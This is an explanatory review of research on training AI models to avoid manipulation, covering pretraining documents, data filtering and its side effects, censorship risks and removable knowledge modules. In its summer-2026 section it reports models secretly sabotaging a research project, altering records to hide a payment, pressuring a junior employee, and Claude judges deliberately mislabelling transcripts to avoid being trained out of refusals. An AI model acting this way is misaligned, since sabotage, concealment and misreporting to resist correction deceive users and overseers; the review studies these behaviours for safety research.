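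Of the examples in the data, 8,028 fit both motives, so the model could not learn from them which one to adopt. The contrary examples made up 2% of the data, but they were the only ones that distinguished the motives, and they all favoured the same one. The last column shows how much such examples matter. In the control, 164 examples favouring the charter produced 77% adherence without any charter documents, not far below the 90% produced by 190 million tokens of them.

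Such a small addition would barely have changed the behavior of the perfect imitator from the earlier sections. After 150 honest passages brought its coercion rate down to 10%, four new coercive passages would raise the rate to 24 in 204, or about 12%. To explain a fall from 90% to 13% by counting alone, each of the 164 examples would need to have as much effect as 3.6% of all the charter documents, or about 7 million tokens. Token for token, fine-tuning examples in the format of the task clearly have much more effect than text that merely describes it.

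The contaminated model answered quiz questions about the charter's clauses as well as the uncontaminated one, listed the rules correctly when asked how it would pick a crew, and stated a preference for fairness over profit about as often. A developer could hardly have told the two models apart by interviewing them. But the contaminated model abandoned the charter more readily as the charter's crew became more expensive, whereas the uncontaminated model chose that crew at every price tested.

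This is an ordinary risk for an assistant that sells things. A retailer might fine-tune a model on 8,000 of its support transcripts, most of which show a polite agent solving a problem. Those polite transcripts fit both an assistant that respects customers and one that wants to keep them subscribed. If 164 of the 8,000 show an agent using guilt to stop a cancellation, only those 164 are evidence for one motive over the other. Searching all the transcripts for pressure tactics would be much cheaper than adding millions of tokens of documents before fine-tuning.

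Documents offered partial protection in a more realistic setting. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on email agents from *Model Spec Midtraining*, but reversed some of the fine-tuning answers so that they contradicted the specification, while the rest supported it. The table gives the rate of harmful actions for one of the two models.

| Share of answers that contradict the specification | With documents | Without documents |
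|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

At 20%, the model with documents reached 67%, about the rate of the original model without any of this training. The other model was less sensitive and returned to its starting rate only at 80%. Li, Wichers and colleagues had found their method more resistant to contrary examples, but Baines and colleagues point out that the relevant curve in that work starts at about 50% misbehaviour, which leaves it little room to rise.

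Documents about responsible AIs did not protect Tice and colleagues' models from training on harmful advice, and Jose and Stastny's documents about reward hacking did not stop the broader misalignment that followed. Labels in pretraining held up better than fine-tuning against hostile prompts in Korbak and colleagues' test, but that test involved no further training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still knew less biology after 10,000 steps of training on the removed subject.

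Restoring missing knowledge seems harder than reversing a disposition, because a model has to relearn the facts but can already act greedily or use guilt. This suggests that changes aimed at manipulation will be easier to undo than changes that remove knowledge, since the former are meant to alter the disposition and keep the knowledge.

Documents may work better when they explain in advance how the model should interpret the bad examples. The quarantine token was based on this idea, and O'Brien and colleagues' control experiments support it. A model that got the same system prompts but no documents defining the token became as misaligned as one with no intervention. Documents about AIs that deceive people or help malicious users also reduced the harm from bad medical and financial advice, though the documents did not focus on that type of misbehaviour. A developer could write similar documents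 about sales pressure before training on real sales transcripts, but ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well in that study and costs much less.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ less in how many documents they used than in what they did next.

| Study | What the documents describe | Later training | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's own constitution, and AIs that behave admirably | Reinforcement learning that rewards harmlessness | Large |
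| Li, Wichers and colleagues | The reasons behind a specification | Conversations that follow the specification | Large |
| OpenAI | Fictional AIs choosing well or badly | Reasoning training with no safety content | Small, except near the documents' own scenarios |
| Baines and colleagues | Rules for an invented clerk | Examples that fit two motives, with or without contrary ones | Large without contrary examples, small with them |

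Most of this makes sense if the documents mainly affect what later training leaves open. When the later examples fit several motives, the documents influence which one the model adopts. When the examples support the documents, the two reinforce each other, but when even a few examples clearly favour something else, the model follows the examples. If this is right, the documents cannot replace careful post-training, and their benefit depends on how clean that post-training is.

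OpenAI's result is hard to explain, since reasoning training on mathematics does not teach a model to deceive anyone and so should not have counteracted the documents. One possible reason is that the post-training contained no demonstrations of the documents' values. In Li, Wichers and colleagues' experiments, documents alone had much less effect than documents combined with demonstrations. Another possible reason is the choice of character in the documents. Kutasov and colleagues wrote about Claude by name and then trained a model to be Claude, whereas Tice and colleagues' documents describe a variety of fictional AIs that the finished assistant may not identify with. Reasoning training may also shift a model's values itself. It rewards getting a result, and in the charter experiment the outcome-based reward moved every model towards profit even though the reward did not favour profit.

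The evidence that documents shape which motive a model learns is also less consistent than it appears in the table. In a simple demonstration, Li, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same preferences about cheese. One had been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, the other on documents that explained them by loyalty to American products. Each model's preferences on new subjects, such as art and politics, then matched the explanation in its documents. Baines and colleagues repeated this on six models and tested whether the documents had an effect that appeared only in combination with the fine-tuning. They found a clear effect in six of twelve cases and a marginal one in another. Most of their results rest on a single training run each, and they expect companies to have better methods than the published ones used in the study.

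A fairer comparison would use the same documents and base model throughout and vary only the later training. One copy of the model would be trained with harmlessness rewards, another on reasoning tasks, and a third with a reward for keeping customers subscribed, which is the kind most likely to teach manipulation. Copies of a control model trained without the documents would go through the same three kinds of training. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

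### What models still did in summer 2026

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors with the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, and Opus 4.5 did not blackmail anyone in Anthropic's original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for new failures in 14 models from six companies, using simulated workplaces in which an automated auditor plays the other people. They ran most scenarios 20 times per model. Because they deliberately looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, the rates show that a behaviour recurs but can't be used to rank the companies.

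Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a research project it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. In another scenario, a founder who is closing a company hides from his investors a payment to himself. In all 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in ways that could conceal the payment. GPT-5.5 did so in 13 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Deceiving investors is manipulation, but here the models mostly did what their user wanted.

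In the case closest to unprompted manipulation, Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to overstate a safety result, raised it with management, and was told the matter was closed. It tried to email outside auditors, but the message did not go through. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was afraid of losing her job. Atlas told her, "I'm not asking you to be a whistleblower," but it also gave her the files, warned that the link to them might soon disappear, and said that other laboratories were praising the false figure. When she decided to raise the question in a channel shared with those laboratories, Atlas drafted the message.

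Atlas's influence was partly rational persuasion, because much of what it told Jenny was true within the story and it warned her of the risks. The pressure came from the sequence of messages, so a classifier that read them one at a time would probably not flag most of them. Lynch and colleagues give no rate for this behaviour because they had no reliable automated judge for it. The behaviour also doesn't closely match the blackmail tests that developers have trained against. Atlas was trying to stop a misleading claim, which was a legitimate concern.

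Even the fall in blackmail may be partly due to models recognising the test. Lynch and colleagues cite related Anthropic work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

Lynch and colleagues also found models acting to preserve certain values. They asked models to grade transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that transcripts with this label would help train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the prompt reversed the consequence. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11.1% of transcripts under the first prompt,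 but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models hold strongly.

A developer who wants a model's aversion to manipulation to survive later training should therefore check how it survives. The Claude judges protected a value by giving the people responsible for correcting them false reports of what they had read. Some did so even when they could decline to answer. Opus 4.8 returned the wrong label in 16.7% of cases when it had that option.

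## What a model loses when it knows less about manipulation

Many honest uses of an assistant depend on knowledge of manipulation, so removing that knowledge altogether would harm those uses. The reason to consider removing it is that further training can quickly undo a good disposition but takes longer to restore missing knowledge.

A model that knows less about manipulation is worse at spotting scams. If a man pastes in a text message warning that his bank will freeze his account within the hour, the assistant has to see that the deadline is meant to stop him from phoning the bank. Advising someone in a coercive relationship is harder. A woman may write that her partner cries whenever she visits her sister, that she has stopped going, and that she would like to be more considerate. She doesn't mention manipulation, and an assistant that didn't recognise the pattern might reply with tips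 on being considerate.

Knowledge of manipulation helps a language model find abuse in long exchanges of messages for moderators, write frightening blackmailers for novelists, and write sample phishing emails good enough to fool the bank staff being trained with them. It also helps a model recognize attempts to manipulate it. An agent that reads email and makes payments will receive fake invoices marked "final notice", and some users try flattery or invented emergencies to get a model to break its rules.

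Fiction and training material require a model to write manipulation well, which is also what a fraudster wants. For the other uses, the model only needs to recognise and explain manipulation. It would therefore lose much less usefulness if filtering removed its ability to write manipulative text and left its ability to recognise it. No published study seems to have tested this for manipulation, but there is evidence about toxicity.

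### What toxicity filters did to recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. For some versions, they removed every document that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on online comments. They measured how readily each model wrote toxic text and, after fine-tuning it on labelled examples, how well it recognised toxic text. The table shows the results for C4 as changes from the unfiltered model.

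| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +16% | +1.4% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and reduced the model's ability to recognise toxicity by about a twentieth on average. The losses were larger on the two hardest tests, which use examples designed to fool classifiers. Scores on these fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on an easier test fell by less than a point. Manipulation is probably more like the hard examples, because a manipulator usually tries not to be noticed. These losses remained even after the models were fine-tuned to recognise toxicity, whereas an assistant may have had no training on messages like the one about the sister.

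Some of the loss could come from training on less text, since the strictest filter also lowered scores on unrelated questions by 2.7% on average. But a filter for low-quality text removed more than half of C4 and improved recognition by 1.8%, so having less text cannot explain all of the loss.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritize recognition during pretraining, because other methods can reduce toxic output later. The earlier finding that some toxic training text makes a model easier to correct supports this advice, as does an experiment in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). They filtered C4 so strictly that only 22% of its documents remained. The filtered model wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for 41% of toxic prompts, compared with 87% for the unfiltered model. Screening the unfiltered model's outputs with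 a classifier instead lowered the rate to 31%. The strict filter also reduced the F1 score of a toxicity detector built on the model's internal activations from 0.78 to 0.73.

### Whose text disappears

Filters also remove some people's writing more than others'. Welbl and colleagues found that their unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering made its predictions worse for the women than for the men. Filtering also worsened predictions of tweets in African-American English more than predictions of tweets in White-aligned English.

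Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern without filtering any pretraining data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic comments or steered it away from toxic text during generation. One steering method doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They attribute this to the labels the methods rely on. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and because abusers often target minorities, classifiers learn to associate the names of minority groups with toxicity.

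Word lists can do even more damage. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the list of "bad" words that C4's makers used to exclude offensive pages. The list excluded 42% of documents in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Many of the excluded pages were about science, medicine or law.

A more recent test found smaller differences that varied by filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of people that each removed. A word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Two of the three toxicity classifiers removed women at more than twice the rate of men, though always less than 1% of mentions. The third, Perspective API, removed both at almost the same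 rate. Two text-quality filters removed more men than women.

A manipulation filter would probably remove much of what victims and the people helping them have written. Support forum posts about an abusive partner often quote the threats and guilt trips word for word, as do fraud warnings and court judgments. A classifier that looks for guilt trips will tend to flag these pages.

### How much innocent text a filter removes

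Most of the text that a manipulation filter removes could be innocent, even if the classifier is fairly good. Take a corpus of 500 billion tokens, the size that Tice and colleagues used for pretraining, and suppose that 1% of it, or 5 billion tokens, is manipulative. A classifier that catches 80% of the manipulative text and wrongly flags 5% of the rest removes

0.80 × 5 billion + 0.05 × 495 billion = 4 billion + 24.75 billion = 28.75 billion tokens.

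About 86% of the removed text is innocent, and a billion manipulative tokens remain. In general, if a share π of the corpus is manipulative, and the classifier catches a share r of that and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

innocent share of what is removed = (1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + πr].

The table shows how the result changes with these assumptions. The last row uses the error rates of the best classifier that Wang and colleagues tested on film dialogues, which were unusually hard cases.

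| Manipulative share of corpus | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Tokens removed | Innocent share of removed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 28.75 billion | 86% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 8.95 billion | 55% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 43.75 billion | 54% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 25.4 billion | 98% |
| 1% | 84% | 39% | 197 billion | 98% |

The loss in the first row is small, at less than 6% of the corpus. The word list that Tice and colleagues used to filter out AI discourse flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data, and they made up for the removed text by repeating some of the remaining documents.

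But false alarms aren't spread evenly across the corpus. Suppose that 2.5 billion of the innocent tokens explain manipulation, in fraud warnings, advice columns and psychology textbooks, and that the classifier wrongly flags 60% of them because they quote so many examples. Its average false-alarm rate could still be 5% if it flagged 4.7% of the other innocent tokens. The model would lose 80% of the examples of manipulation and 60% of the explanations of it. Repeating other documents would restore the size of the corpus but not the lost examples and explanations.

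A second, more careful classifier could check the 28.75 billion flagged tokens. If it confirmed 90% of the correct flags and cleared 80% of the false ones, the filter would remove 3.6 billion manipulative tokens and about 5 billion that aren't manipulative. But the second classifier would probably misjudge the same pages as the first, such as support forums full of quoted threats. Labelling the flagged text instead would avoid deleting any of it.

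### Knowing the tricks without using them

The main argument for keeping the knowledge is that a model can know about manipulation without manipulating anyone, as a fraud investigator knows about fraud without committing it. The results on toxicity partly support this. Filtering the pretraining data reduced both toxic output and the model's ability to recognize toxicity, so the two are linked during pretraining, but output fell about ten times as much as recognition. Screening the model's outputs reduced the toxic text that reached the reader without changing what the model knew.

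The opposing worry is that users will ask a model to help them manipulate people. A model that can explain how a scammer creates false urgency can usually write the scam message too, and a model that writes a convincing blackmailer for a novelist will also do so for a blackmailer who claims to be a novelist. A model that had never learned to write a good blackmail letter could not produce one even if its refusals failed.

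How serious this is depends on what the model adds to what the user could do alone. A fraudster gains mainly from having a model do work, such as writing a thousand letters, each tailored to its recipient. A filtered model may have enough general skill with language to write them.

Removing knowledge of manipulation from a model may also hurt victims more than fraudsters. A fraudster knows what kind of letter he wants and can paste examples into the prompt, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used facts from the prompt nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A victim who doesn't recognize the manipulation she is describing can't supply the missing knowledge.

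The case for filtering is stronger for models with public weights, since nobody can refuse or monitor requests once people have downloaded the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can notice a customer who asks it for a thousand threatening letters.

Filtering out text about AI raises the same problem. Tice and colleagues trained a model with most AI discourse filtered out, and it chose fewer bad options than their ordinary model. But in an online discussion of the results, one of the researchers said that they did not expect to recommend this filtering, because it would probably make models' understanding of AI dramatically worse. Such models would be less useful for alignment research and could give policymakers and the public poor advice about the risks of advanced AI.

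Another participant in the discussion argued that ignorance could make a model easier to corrupt. A model that has never read about reward hacking may be less likely to try it. But if it discovers a hack by chance during training and is rewarded, it has less context for understanding what it is doing and may generalise worse from the experience. The same could be true of manipulation. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate simulated users who rewarded it with good ratings. A model that knew nothing about manipulation might learn the same behaviour and be less able to recognise it as wrong.

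### The censorship objection

A filter that removes manipulative text can also remove other text that someone wants to suppress. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods are dual-use, meaning they can serve both good and harmful ends. For example, a developer can filter out weapons instructions, and a government can filter out accounts of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

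Ball and Hackemann cite reports that Chinese companies remove "problematic" material from training data and compile lists of keywords that violate "core socialist values". The Communist Party's newspaper has also produced a training corpus of "mainstream values". Censorship can also spread to models whose developers never intended it. Ball and Hackemann write that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the text available in that language.

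Filtering is the hardest of these methods to misuse because it takes access to the whole training pipeline and enormous computing power, while changing a system prompt takes almost no resources. But filtering has the deepest effect, because a model can't supply missing information unless later training or the prompt provides it. It may also be harder for users to notice. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a protest, users can tell that something is off limits, but a chatbot that has never read about the protest may give an incomplete history.

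Manipulation would be an especially convenient category for a censor. Whether a document describes how to culture a virus is mostly a factual question, but a government could call almost any opposition leaflet manipulative, because leaflets often appeal to fear, guilt and urgency.

Ball and Hackemann discuss the objections to their argument that governments can already ban models outright and that courts and regulation in liberal democracies limit what companies and officials can do. They want alignment research to continue. They propose that developers disclose their training data and methods, at least to independent auditors, and that researchers build tests that can detect missing or suppressed information without the developer's cooperation.

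Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent developers tend not to publish their filtering scripts or results. A developer who filters for manipulation could at least publish its definition of manipulation, the filter's threshold and a random sample of the removed pages. Readers who found election leaflets or support forums in the sample would know that the model's training data was missing some of that material.

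### Knowledge that can be switched off

Instead of keeping or deleting the knowledge, a developer might confine it to a removable part of the model. Rathi and Radford attribute the failure of unlearning partly to how models are organised, which makes it hard to remove one subject cleanly. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) organise the model from the start of pretraining so that a subject can be removed later. Their method, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic, is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

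Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a block called an MLP, which transforms the information passing through the layer. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small extra block, or module, for each subject that the developer may want to remove. The layer's output is

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …,

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module are both on. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so much of the new knowledge ends up in the module. When the model trains on ordinary text, a random module is sometimes switched on too, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules. After training, the developer can switch off a module to remove most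 of what it holds.

Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching GRAM's modules on and off gave results close to those of five separately filtered models, using the computation of one training run. The results were also close in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When the researchers fine-tuned on about half a million tokens to restore a missing subject, GRAM was about as resistant as data filtering, but the fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method.

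GRAM also worked much better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. The researchers measured what a model still knew as the fraction of an ordinary model's training computation that would give equally good predictions on the removed subject. This fraction was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, where a lower fraction means the model knew less. The researchers suggest that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. This would help with manipulation, since no classifier will find all the manipulative text. But the experiment tested only missing labels, and a manipulation classifier would also produce many wrong labels.

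Manipulation may be harder to isolate than virology. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones. In a small experiment on children's stories, they made four story topics removable. With the module for deadline stories switched off, the model still scored 0.61 on such stories, and a model trained without them scored 0.65. Both scores are high, probably because the other stories teach most of what a model needs to write about a deadline. Ordinary novels and conversations would likewise teach the core a great deal about guilt and pressure, even if every flagged passage went to the module.

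It is also unknown how post-training would affect the separation. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, has not used GRAM in any production model, and is not sure it ever will.

Deciding who gets the module would also be difficult. Few people need detailed virology, so a company could switch that module on for approved laboratories. Almost everyone needs help recognising manipulation, including the man with the message from his bank, who is unlikely to apply for special access. A developer could instead send only examples of manipulation, such as scam emails, to the module and leave the explanations in the core. The assistant would then have textbook knowledge of manipulation but less practice in writing it. This would require a classifier that can tell a threat from a page that quotes one. A developer could also switch the module on while the model examines the bank message and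 off while it writes the reply. Nobody seems to have tried either approach.
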